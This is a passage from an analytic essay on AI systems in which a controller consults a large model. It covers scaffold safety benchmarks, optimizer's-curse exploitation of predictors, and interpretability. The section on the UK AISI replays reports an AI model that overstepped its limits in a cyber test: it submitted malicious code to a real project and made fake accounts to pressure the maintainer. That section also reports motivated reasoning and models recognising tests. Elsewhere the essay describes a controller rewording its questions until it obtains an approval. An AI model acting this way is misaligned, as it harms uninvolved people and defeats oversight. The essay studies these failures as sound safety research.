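The idea of using intelligence without agency predates language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would work out options and let people choose among them, as a map program does with routes. Yudkowsky replied that a program that searches for the best plan already needs a standard for what is best, and that people may be unable to check the plan it finds. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because a system that can act, and can choose what to learn and compute, will perform better.

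The advice arrangement fits this history awkwardly because the large model only returns text, as a tool would, but a controller makes the choices that were supposed to be left to a person. Gwern's prediction about competition looks right so far, since developers have trained frontier models to use tools and complete long tasks.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. Their proposed system would build theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals. It could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and software could block the action if that estimate exceeded a set threshold. At the invoice desk, a large predictor would check the controller's payments instead of suggesting them. It would have to be a different kind of model from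 those that controllers call today.

### Large models are now trained agents

The large models in ToolOrchestra, Fugu and Anthropic's advisor tool have all been post-trained, so arguments about pure predictors apply to them only if they are still predictors underneath. Hubinger and colleagues call one version of this idea the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, RLHF leaves a predictor in place and only determines what it predicts, such as the words of a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues hold a similar view of current models. Hubinger and colleagues considered the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

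Training could produce unintended goals in two ways. First, a predictor has to represent how goal-directed people choose their actions, and training might reuse that mechanism to choose the model's own outputs. Second, the desired assistant might be harder to specify than a simple aim that earns the same reward, so training might favor the simple aim. Mixing ordinary prediction into the later training could make the first failure less likely.

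Post-training also weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument. When developers reward a model for completing software tasks, its choices in training change files and test results over many steps. That experience no longer fits an account in which the consequences of a choice end with the next prediction. Their argument still applies to imitation, but developers now add a great deal of other training.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

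In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 gave researchers an unplanned example of how a large model behaves when someone else sets its goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

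In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with a simulator that supplied all the tool results, so nothing reached the internet. The setup had no small controller, but its one model ran in an agent loop, much as a large model does in a delegation arrangement.

The replays come close to a direct test of the scaffold view. On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, which serves as the model's memory. This summary is the kind of readable store that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to it that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it questions about the situation.

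After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition in the text stopped most of the attacks, but facts that should have led to the same decision did not. The kind of language agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe would have changed its plan when its recorded beliefs changed. They also expected that asking a model for the pros and cons of a plan would show how it would act. In these replays, six of the seven models often continued the attack even though, when asked about the same situation, they answered that it would cause real harm.

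The same gap is mildly encouraging for Herd's internal review. The scaffold might have stopped many of the attacks if it had asked the model the question before each risky step and blocked the step when the answer was bad. This is an inference, and the replays differed from Herd's design because the model answered while seeing the same summary it had used for the task.

A reviewer could also share the planner's bias. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, which real developers write too. Every invalid reason the researchers found, in any model, supported that same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They think the models probably reasoned this way because it helped them complete the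 assigned task, though the evidence for this cause is indirect.

Eight models also went through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario was a security exercise in which the model could attack an unrelated outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason the model wrote in its reasoning for stopping short in other runs.

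| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
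| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

With the task and surroundings held constant, the rate ranged from 0 to 60 per cent depending on the model. This is strong evidence against the idea that the text around a model determines how it behaves. As the last column shows, GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier.

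The figures for the newer models are harder to interpret. The later Claude models much more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests better. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed them.

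In this incident, the goal came from the testers' text, and the model's training had more influence on what the model was willing to do to reach it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes this incident and three earlier ones involving Claude models to a failure of operational security, to motivated reasoning, and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

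A large model's training can also stop it from serving a goal it has been given. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in some of the work.

These differences matter when a controller chooses among several large models. If its reward has taught it to avoid models that refuse or stop, its choices could produce the worst conduct available in the pool, even if it has no harmful goal of its own and its instructions are entirely proper.

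### Changing the scaffold around the same model

If the scaffold view is right, behavior should change when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. Several benchmarks from 2026 have tested this, mostly by measuring attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a malicious request, document or tool leads an agent to do something harmful.

*ActBench* (2026) finds that the model affects attack success more than the scaffold does. With the scaffold fixed, changing the model changed the attack success rate by 84.3 per cent, although performance on harmless tasks hardly changed. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, attacks succeeded at least 73.7 per cent of the time in all six scaffolds, so the scaffold could have changed the rate by at most 26.3 points. *HarnessRisk* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since changing the scaffold altered one model's attack success rate more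 than fourfold.

The two results are compatible, because a rate that rises from 5 to 20 per cent has quadrupled but moved by only 15 percentage points. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) suggests another explanation, that the scaffold affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Its weaker models caused harm in most scaffolds, while a stronger model might cause harm in one scaffold and avoid it in another on the same task. A model that goes along with nearly every attack has little good conduct for a different scaffold to preserve. But some models with similar skill in that benchmark differed widely in safety, so ability is not the whole explanation.

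A scaffold can also make a model less cautious than it is by itself. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with scientific agents built on them. Some scaffolds made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and others left it about the same or slightly safer. The largest changes appeared when an automated attacker kept rewording its requests. The attacker succeeded on 2 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38 to 60 per cent when the model ran inside an agent.

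*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) suggests that the model and the scaffold play different roles in avoiding risk. Its agents used add-on instructions from third parties, some of them risky. The model mainly affected whether an agent recognised a risk and found a safer way to do the task, while the scaffold determined whether the agent could stop a risky procedure altogether. For example, detecting a changed bank account is of limited use if the scaffold gives the model no way to halt the payment.

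For milder failings, such as bias and excessive agreement with the user, scaffolds seem to matter less on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and lowered the score by 7.3 points.

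The average combined large effects in opposite directions. On questions that tested whether a model simply agrees with the user, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Much of the effect probably came from the form of the question, because the copies usually received their part without the multiple-choice options. Gringras also cites a study of 750 tasks for agents in physical environments, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

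A controller that writes subtasks does something similar to the splitting scaffold. A large model can be cautious only about what it sees. If a controller asks one model to draft a letter about new bank details and another to prepare a payment, neither may have enough information to recognise a fraud that both would have refused to help with. The harm would then come from how the controller divided the work, even if the controller was neither trained nor instructed to cause it.

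*Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular scaffold and environment. The evidence supports that description better than the view that goals sit in the controller or the view that they sit in the model. The text given to the large model sets its task, and explicit prohibitions in that text have a strong but imperfect effect. The large model's training strongly affects which methods it will use, and the scaffold affects how much of that model's caution remains.

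### Swapping both parts at the invoice desk

Most of these experiments change the scaffold around one model. In a composed system, a tester also has to separate the controller's effect from the large model's, which means testing every combination of the two. Suppose the firm tests two controllers with two large models on the same invoices. The system can settle each invoice quickly only by skipping a required phone call to the supplier. The percentages below are invented and show how often the system skips the call.

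| Controller | Large model A | Large model B |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 2% | 12% |
| Controller 2 | 3% | 30% |

With large model A, the choice of controller barely matters. Replacing A with B adds 10 points under controller 1 and 27 under controller 2. The tendency to skip the call seems to come from large model B, and controller 2 restrains it less than controller 1 does. A firm that tested its controllers only with large model A would have judged them almost equally safe.

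The firm should run the comparison once with the large model as an adviser and once with the large model operating the payment tool, because controller 1 can reject bad advice but may never see a payment it has delegated. It could then repeat the runs without the rule about phone calls. If the rate hardly changes for some combination, the written rule was not controlling that system's behavior, however clearly it stated the goal.

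## What goes wrong when a controller searches through a model's predictions

A composed system can fail even when neither part has a harmful goal. Suppose the controller generates many plans, uses the large model to predict how well each would turn out, and carries out the one with the best prediction. Some predictions will be too high and others too low, so the chosen plan is especially likely to be one whose prediction is too high. The problem can get worse as the controller compares more plans.

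### The fireball game

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem when they trained a controller entirely inside a predictor. They used a version of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a maximum of 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 counts as solving the game.

A program first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. A network with 4.4 million parameters learned from these recordings to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, with 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next 64 numbers after a given move, and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game. The controller was a table of only 1,088 weights that turned the current 64 numbers and the second network's internal memory into a move. An evolutionary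 method produced 64 versions of the controller at a time, ran each one 16 times inside the simulation, and favored those that survived longest.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Evolutionary training selected for whatever kept the simulated player alive, so it produced these tricks without anyone intending them. The controller could also read the predictor's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

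Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the predictor's temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained a controller at each setting and tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
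| Random moves | n/a | 210 |

The controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than random moves. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller survived, so evolution had little basis for choosing among them. The result in the top row therefore reflects the predictor's large errors more than a controller's clever exploitation of them.

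Added randomness helped by letting the predictor produce less likely events, such as a monster firing, and by making tricks unreliable. A sequence of moves that removes a fireball works only if the predictor responds in a particular way, and with more randomness the response varies from run to run. Dodging works more consistently, so evolution favors it. At a setting of 1.30, the simulation became so hard that the controller learned less. Identifying 1.15 as the best setting required tests in the real game, not just simulated scores.

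### The largest error sets the limit

A short calculation shows how much a controller can lose by trusting predictions. Suppose the firm with the invoice desk also has its controller choose a monthly payment timetable. Paying some suppliers early earns discounts, and paying others later avoids bank charges. The controller proposes timetables, and the large model predicts how much each would save.

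Let *v*(*a*) be the true saving from timetable *a* and *m*(*a*) the predicted saving, and suppose the two never differ by more than *e* for any timetable the controller considers. If *b* is the best timetable and *c* is the one the controller chooses, then

*v*(*c*) ≥ *m*(*c*) − *e* ≥ *m*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *v*(*b*) − 2*e*.

The first step holds because the prediction for *c* is at most *e* too high, the second because the controller chose *c* for having the highest prediction, and the third because the prediction for *b* is at most *e* too low. If no prediction is wrong by more than €200, the firm saves at most €400 less than it could have.

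*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for planners that minimise a predicted cost. The paper stresses that *e* is the largest error over all the plans considered, which an average can hide. Suppose the large model predicts 999 timetables exactly and overrates one worthless timetable by €50,000. Its average error is €50, but if no other timetable saves as much as €50,000, the controller will pick the worthless one every time.

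*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that the loss depends on the errors for just two plans:

*v*(*b*) − *v*(*c*) ≤ [*v*(*b*) − *m*(*b*)] + [*m*(*c*) − *v*(*c*)].

The first bracket is how much the predictor underrates the best plan, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. Overrating a plan that the controller rejects does no harm, but the controller's search tends to pick overrated plans.

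### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. About 93.3 per cent of these errors are below 1.5*s*, so the chance that ten errors are all below 1.5*s* is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The largest of ten errors is therefore typically around 1.5*s*. With 100 plans, the same reasoning gives about 2.5*s*. The exact averages are 1.54*s* and 2.51*s*. The prediction for any given plan is right on average, but the highest prediction is too high by these amounts on average.

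*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. In its example with three equally good options, the winner is overrated by 0.85*s*. The firm would be disappointed by the result but would lose nothing by its choice, because no other option was better. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their figures.

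More search makes the choice itself worse when the predictor is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose the large model correctly predicts that the firm's usual timetable saves €1,000. Its predictions for unfamiliar timetables, which would really save nothing, have errors with a standard deviation of €1,000. If the controller compares the usual timetable with three unfamiliar ones, the chance that it picks a worthless one is 40 per cent. With the same predictor, the chance is 82 per cent for ten unfamiliar timetables and almost 100 per cent for a hundred.

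Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before comparing them. In the simplest case, where true values have mean *μ* and standard deviation *t*, the adjusted prediction is

*μ* + [*t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)] × (prediction − *μ*).

If the firm knows from experience that savings from unfamiliar timetables average zero, with a standard deviation of €500, a predicted saving of €2,500 shrinks to €500, and the usual timetable is the better choice. The method depends on knowing *s*, which is hardest to estimate for plans unlike anything in the training data.

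A better predictor reduces the problem but is unlikely to remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a predictor exploitable if it ranks one policy, or way of acting, above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if a controller may choose any policy, including policies that change over time, every predictor is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. Because some of these errors could be too small to matter, the paper also defines a weaker standard that ignores small ones, and derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead a controller can plan and still meet that standard.

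### More search, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens as a planner searches for longer. Their standard planner generates 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and generates 300 more like those. It repeats this for 30 rounds. In their Wall task, an agent has to get through a door into another room.

The planner's current plan solved 56 per cent of the Wall problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20 only 44 per cent was real, so the planner was selecting mostly on the predictor's errors.

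The predictor couldn't identify its own bad plans. Given one plan that worked and one that failed, its predicted cost would have identified the failure 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Measures of how unusual the predicted future looked did little better. For nearly every failed plan, the predicted ending resembled a real scene from the training data.

Wall is an extreme case because its training data contained a fault. In the images, the agent moved twice as far for each action as in the recorded positions. The predictor learned both rates, still scored normally on validation data, and underestimated how far actions would carry the agent. But the problem also appeared elsewhere. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of predictor, task and planner. In seven of them, including three that did not involve Wall, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems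 that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent of them.

The table compares remedies on Wall.

| Method | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates per round | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty when five predictors disagree | 61% |
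| Consistency check | 76% |
| Predictor retrained on corrected data | 82% |

The consistency check uses a small extra network to infer which actions would connect the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. The check added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time. Even with the check, doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success on Wall from 76 to 65 per cent. The check also brought no significant gain for the six planners that were already sound, so it makes sense to test whether a planner needs it.

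Replanning can hide the problem. In the usual Wall benchmark, each search stops after ten rounds and the agent can plan again from wherever it ends up. With this setup, the standard planner solved 88 per cent of the tasks within two plans. An agent that can correct its course may therefore need less protection than one whose actions are final.

Other attempts to limit exploitation have had partial success. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps its search close to actions that the robot's existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested predicted better results than it achieved, and that the gap was somewhat larger for longer plans. The training method deliberately biased value estimates upward, so selection explains only part of the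 gap. The paper found no evidence that its planner combining gradients with random sampling exploited the predictor more than sampling alone.

### What average accuracy misses

Developers usually judge a predictor by its validation error, the average error on held-out data. You et al. tested how well this forecasts a planner's success. In an object-pushing task, three training runs produced predictors with nearly the same validation error, but planners using them succeeded 78, 84 and 92 per cent of the time. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between validation error and success was only 0.024. It rose to 0.62 when they replaced validation error with a measure of accuracy on the states that the planner's own candidates reached.

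Those states matter because a planner's candidates often lead outside the training data. The evidence is limited, since You and colleagues used three random seeds per method and found their new measure no better than measuring success for choosing models. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) similarly concludes that improvements in planning track a decision-based measure more closely than they track prediction error. It recommends testing predictors on fixed sets of executed plans.

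An overseer also needs to know whether a failure comes from the predictor or from the search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same predictor, scoring rule and computing budget. The rest of the failure rate is search error. If one planner fails 40 per cent of the time and another fails 15 per cent under the same conditions, model error is at most 15 percentage points and the first planner's search error is at least 25. In that case, replacing the controller might help more than replacing the large model.

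A controller can also fail because of how it uses predictions. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied controllers that plan many steps ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. These controllers usually score each plan by its predicted final state, which they may never reach. When they instead scored each plan by the predicted state at the point where they would replan, performance recovered on two tasks, with no change to the predictor.

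### Invented states in language-model plans

A language model that plans a task also makes predictions, often without stating them. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues a command to open a door and assumes the door has opened. If it hasn't, the agent may plan several more steps that depend on entering the next room. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of introducing an invented state like this one, a ten-step plan has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one.

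Search could make invented states a bigger problem, because a plan that assumes a convenient event often looks shorter or easier than one that makes the event happen. Song and Cai did not test that effect, but they built a gate that catches invented states before the agent acts. The language model chooses an action and predicts what will change. A small separate model, trained on real transitions, makes its own prediction. The program divides the number of changes that both models predict by the number that at least one predicts. If the score is too low, the language model has to revise its prediction or choose another action.

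Suppose the large model at the invoice desk proposes emailing a supplier about a changed bank account. It predicts that the email will go out and that the supplier will confirm the account. The small model predicts only that the email will go out. The two models agree on one of the two predicted changes, so the score is 0.5, and the program could stop the controller from treating the account as confirmed.

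The system completed 83.8 per cent of its tasks with the gate and 77.2 per cent without it. Most of the large experiments used a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini instead of the model itself. In live runs on the same four kinds of task, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with or without the full method. The full method reduced the share of wrongly predicted states from 17.6 to 3.5 per cent but used about 20 per cent more tokens. On a harder live test of following links through a database of facts, the share fell only from 88.8 to 79.7 per cent.

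The small model did not have to be very accurate. One version predicted 69.8 per cent of transitions correctly and another 99.5 per cent, yet the systems that used them succeeded about equally often. A weaker model can therefore help check a much stronger one if the two make different errors. Song and Cai warn that the results may not hold in messier environments, where the small model could be systematically wrong.

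### When someone else shapes the prediction

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. Some researchers have proposed that agents use a text world model to predict what a computer command will do before running it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone who can influence the command may be able to make a harmful one look harmless. In the paper's example, a clean-up script depends on a setting common on build servers. The world model assumes the setting exists, but the agent's machine lacks it, so the script deletes system files.

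Imgrund and colleagues tested two open world models on 700 short scripts they had designed to be hard to predict. The better one, Qwen-AgentWorld, correctly predicted whether a script would finish normally 91 per cent of the time. But 612 of the scripts finished normally, so always predicting success would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Qwen-AgentWorld was right about 97 per cent of the scripts that finished normally, 49 per cent of those that ran out of time or memory, and 31 per cent of those that ended in an error, although there were only 13 in the last group. It therefore wrongly predicted success more often than it wrongly predicted failure.

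Better training could correct some of these errors. Qwen-AgentWorld already resisted nearly all the instructions hidden in scripts, an attack that often works on ordinary language models. Training cannot remove other limits, because no program can predict the running time of every other program, and a predictor cannot know the current state of a remote server without querying it. A world model's record of past commands also adds a privacy risk, since it may contain secrets that someone later deleted from the real machine.

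Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a world model, so these are warnings about a proposed design. They advise developers to treat both the agent and the world model as untrusted, and to limit the time, memory, tokens and other resources each can use. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. It suggests testing whether a planner seeks out plans that the predictor is uncertain about.

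### Limiting the search

The company that hosts a large model can measure its average accuracy, but it cannot know which unusual plans each customer's controller will submit for prediction. The controller's operator can test those plans more easily. It can run the controller with increasing amounts of search, carry out each chosen plan in a safe copy of the environment, and compare the real results with the predictions. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test. If predicted results keep improving while real ones get worse, the operator should reduce the search or add an independent check.

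An operator can record and cap several parts of the search, including the number of plans, the number of rounds and how far ahead each plan goes. The right cap depends on the task. On Wall, success rose for the first 11 rounds, so stopping after two or three would have given up some of the benefit. A cap also doesn't help when the predictor badly overrates one of the first plans it scores.

Most of this evidence comes from games, simulated rooms and robot arms. It probably applies to controllers that consult language models too, because the selection effect does not depend on the kind of predictor. Such a controller may search even if nobody designed it to. At the invoice desk, it could ask the large model whether a payment is in order, receive a warning, and ask again with different wording or fewer documents. If the large model wrongly approves a bad payment one time in 20, and each rewording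 gives an independent chance of that mistake, a controller that tries 50 wordings has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one approval.

The true figure would be lower, because rewordings of one question are rarely independent. But a controller whose reward depends on finishing tasks could learn to keep asking. In the advice arrangement, the firm's logs contain every question, so the firm can count and limit the attempts for each invoice. It can also show a clerk both the first warning and the later approval before it pays.

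## Which part interpretability can read

The firm's logs can show that a controller kept rewording a question until it got approval, but not what inside the controller led it to do so. Interpretability researchers try to find such causes by studying a network's parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The firm has access to both for its own controller but usually not for a hosted large model, so the controller is easier to study this way, although it does less of the reasoning.

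### Taking a routing head apart

Of all the trained parts in these systems, a routing head is the easiest to explain. Trinity's head, for example, gets its scores by multiplying a hidden state *h* by a table of weights *W*. Only the differences between scores affect the choice, so its preference for model A over model B is

*z*(A) − *z*(B) = Σᵢ [*W*(A, *i*) − *W*(B, *i*)] *h*(*i*).

Each term is the contribution of one number in the hidden state, and the contributions add up exactly to the preference. The calculation takes a fraction of a second.

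A single number in a hidden state rarely means anything by itself, because networks tend to spread a concept over many numbers. An overseer can look for a pattern across these numbers that goes with a recognisable property. For example, the overseer can collect hidden states for invoices with and without a changed bank account and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The overseer can also remove the changed account from an invoice and run the controller again. If the hidden state changes from *h* to *h*′, the scores change by exactly *W*(*h*′ − *h*).

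Suppose the firm has a routing head that chooses between a careful model A and a cheaper model B. The numbers below are invented.

| Property of the invoice | Contribution to A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Long and detailed | +0.9 |
| In a foreign currency | +0.4 |
| Changed bank account | −0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.3 |
| Total | +0.8 |

A lead of 0.8 gives model A a probability of 69 per cent. Without the changed account, the probability would be 73 per cent, so this sign of fraud makes the head slightly less likely to pick the careful model. The firm would want to correct that. But the breakdown is only as reliable as the probes it uses. If long invoices are often in foreign currencies, the split between those two rows is partly arbitrary.

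The calculation also starts from a hidden state that the small language model under the head has already computed over many layers. The head's weights cannot explain why that model represents a changed account as it does. Fugu's training method makes part of this easier to examine. Tang and colleagues split selected weight matrices in the small model into fixed directions, each with its own scale, and train only the scales. The change that training made to a matrix is therefore

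Δ*M* = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ′ − *s*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ,

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ′ are the scales before and after training, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the fixed directions. An overseer with both sets of scales could reset them one at a time and see which ones alter the choice of large model. That would explain what the routing training added, but not what the original language model was already doing.

### Plans inside small game-playing networks

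A routing head makes one choice at a time. If a controller plans several steps ahead, an overseer would like to see the plan before the controller carries it out. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much such plans help in predicting what an agent will do. Their agents played Sokoban levels in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

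Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan by trying out moves in a world model. A third, DRC, is a recurrent network with no world model or planning algorithm, but it does better with more time to compute, as a planner would. A fourth, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if it got all five right.

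When the predictor saw only the current position and move, it was right about MuZero 40 per cent of the time. When it also saw the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately. They did not help at all with predicting whether the agent would step on a certain blue square, probably because the square did not affect the reward, so representing it would not have helped the networks perform better.

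Chung and colleagues also predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA by running copies of them inside a world model. With an accurate world model, this worked even better than giving the predictor MuZero's or Thinker's plans. They then made the world model less reliable in three ways, such as by replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with no move. This generally hurt predictions based on simulation more than predictions based on plans. The researchers suggest that a planner can still form a usable plan from imperfect forecasts, while a simulated agent may meet strange situations and act differently than it normally would.

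A controller that uses a large predictor to compare plans resembles MuZero. Its plans already exist as separate records, so storing them takes few resources and may give an overseer time to step in. But they are only forecasts of its behavior, because MuZero plans again after every move and can change course. The evidence comes from one game. Chung and colleagues also warn that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that would have done nothing wrong.

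In 2025, Bush and colleagues, who included Chung, found that DRC's activations do contain plans. They trained probes on the activations for each square of the board. The probes could predict the side from which the player would next enter a square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. When the researchers added the patterns they had found to the activations, the agent changed its route to match. This makes it unlikely that the probes had only picked up a coincidence.

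Taufeeque and colleagues had reached similar results in 2024 with a 1.29-million-parameter version of DRC. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles on hard levels, which gave it more time to compute. In 2025 they described part of the planning method. Certain groups of activations store the direction a box will move from each square. The network uses them to build paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so another path can form.

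Chung and colleagues' general-purpose predictor had therefore missed much of the information about the plans. People could find the plans once they knew what kind of information to look for. That is harder with the controller at the invoice desk, because its plans don't consist of squares and pushes and it has about 6,200 times as many parameters.

Probes can still help with compact language models. Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier on a small open model's activations, and it was much better at locating the faulty step in a failed run than the model's own answers were. The firm could train a similar probe to detect when its controller's activations register a warning about a bank account, then check how often the controller pays anyway.

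### World models and the search process

Interpreting only the controller misses most of the system's knowledge, which is in the large model. AI safety researchers have debated online whether people could build a safe agent if they could read an AI's world model but not its plans or values. Those who think so argue that people care about abstract things, such as whether a supplier was treated honestly, but a training program can reward only what it can compute. If researchers could find the AI's own concept of honest treatment, they could use it to build a reward for training another agent.

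A composed system is already divided in roughly this way. The firm could reward its controller when the large model's internal state represents that the genuine supplier has received the money. Today's training programs can check only simpler things, such as whether the database ends up in the right state.

The argument depends on two main assumptions. The first, called the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that some ways of dividing up the world are useful to any capable system, so an AI's concepts should mostly be ones that people share or could learn. The second is that the world model is a single store of knowledge in a consistent format. Every part of the AI has to use that knowledge, so a common format would be efficient, and researchers who worked out the format could read the whole store. The AI's habits and rules of thumb don't need a common format, so researchers might have to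 decode them one by one.

The knowledge might be in one place if the system's tasks affect each other. For example, a system that plays chess against people while arguing with them benefits from connecting what it knows about both, because a heated argument can distract an opponent from the game and a lost game can change the opponent's mood. Knowledge in current language models seems less unified. When researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome.

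Critics replied that a world model may contain several versions of the same concept, each matching the human one only roughly, and that training affects which versions exist. Choosing a good concept may therefore be impossible without also controlling how the model learns. Critics also objected that two agents with the same knowledge can have very different purposes. The argument's defender agreed and said this is why the plan is to build a new agent around the world model instead of trusting the old agent.

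One critic worried more about a concept that looks right but is subtly wrong. A controller that searches hard for plans that score well on such a concept is likely to find the cases where the concept fails, just as the controller in the fireball game found the errors in its simulator. Reading the concept correctly would not prevent this if the concept is inaccurate in unusual situations.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed changing the goal of a network's planning process, which he called "retargeting the search". Suppose a trained network contains a general search process that takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would locate this process, find the network's internal representation of the goal they want, such as following its user's instructions, and make that representation the search's input. They would not have to build a new agent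 or design a reward that captures the goal.

This proposal also depends on the network having concepts that people can recognise and a search process that is separate from its goal. A trained network might instead rely on many specialised habits, with its aims spread among them and no single place to change them.

The clearest evidence comes from small networks and is mixed. In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied a network that navigates mazes, often towards a piece of cheese. They identified eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly control where the network went by changing them. But the network had several goals, depending on the context, and it stored the cheese's position redundantly, so no single edit gave full control.

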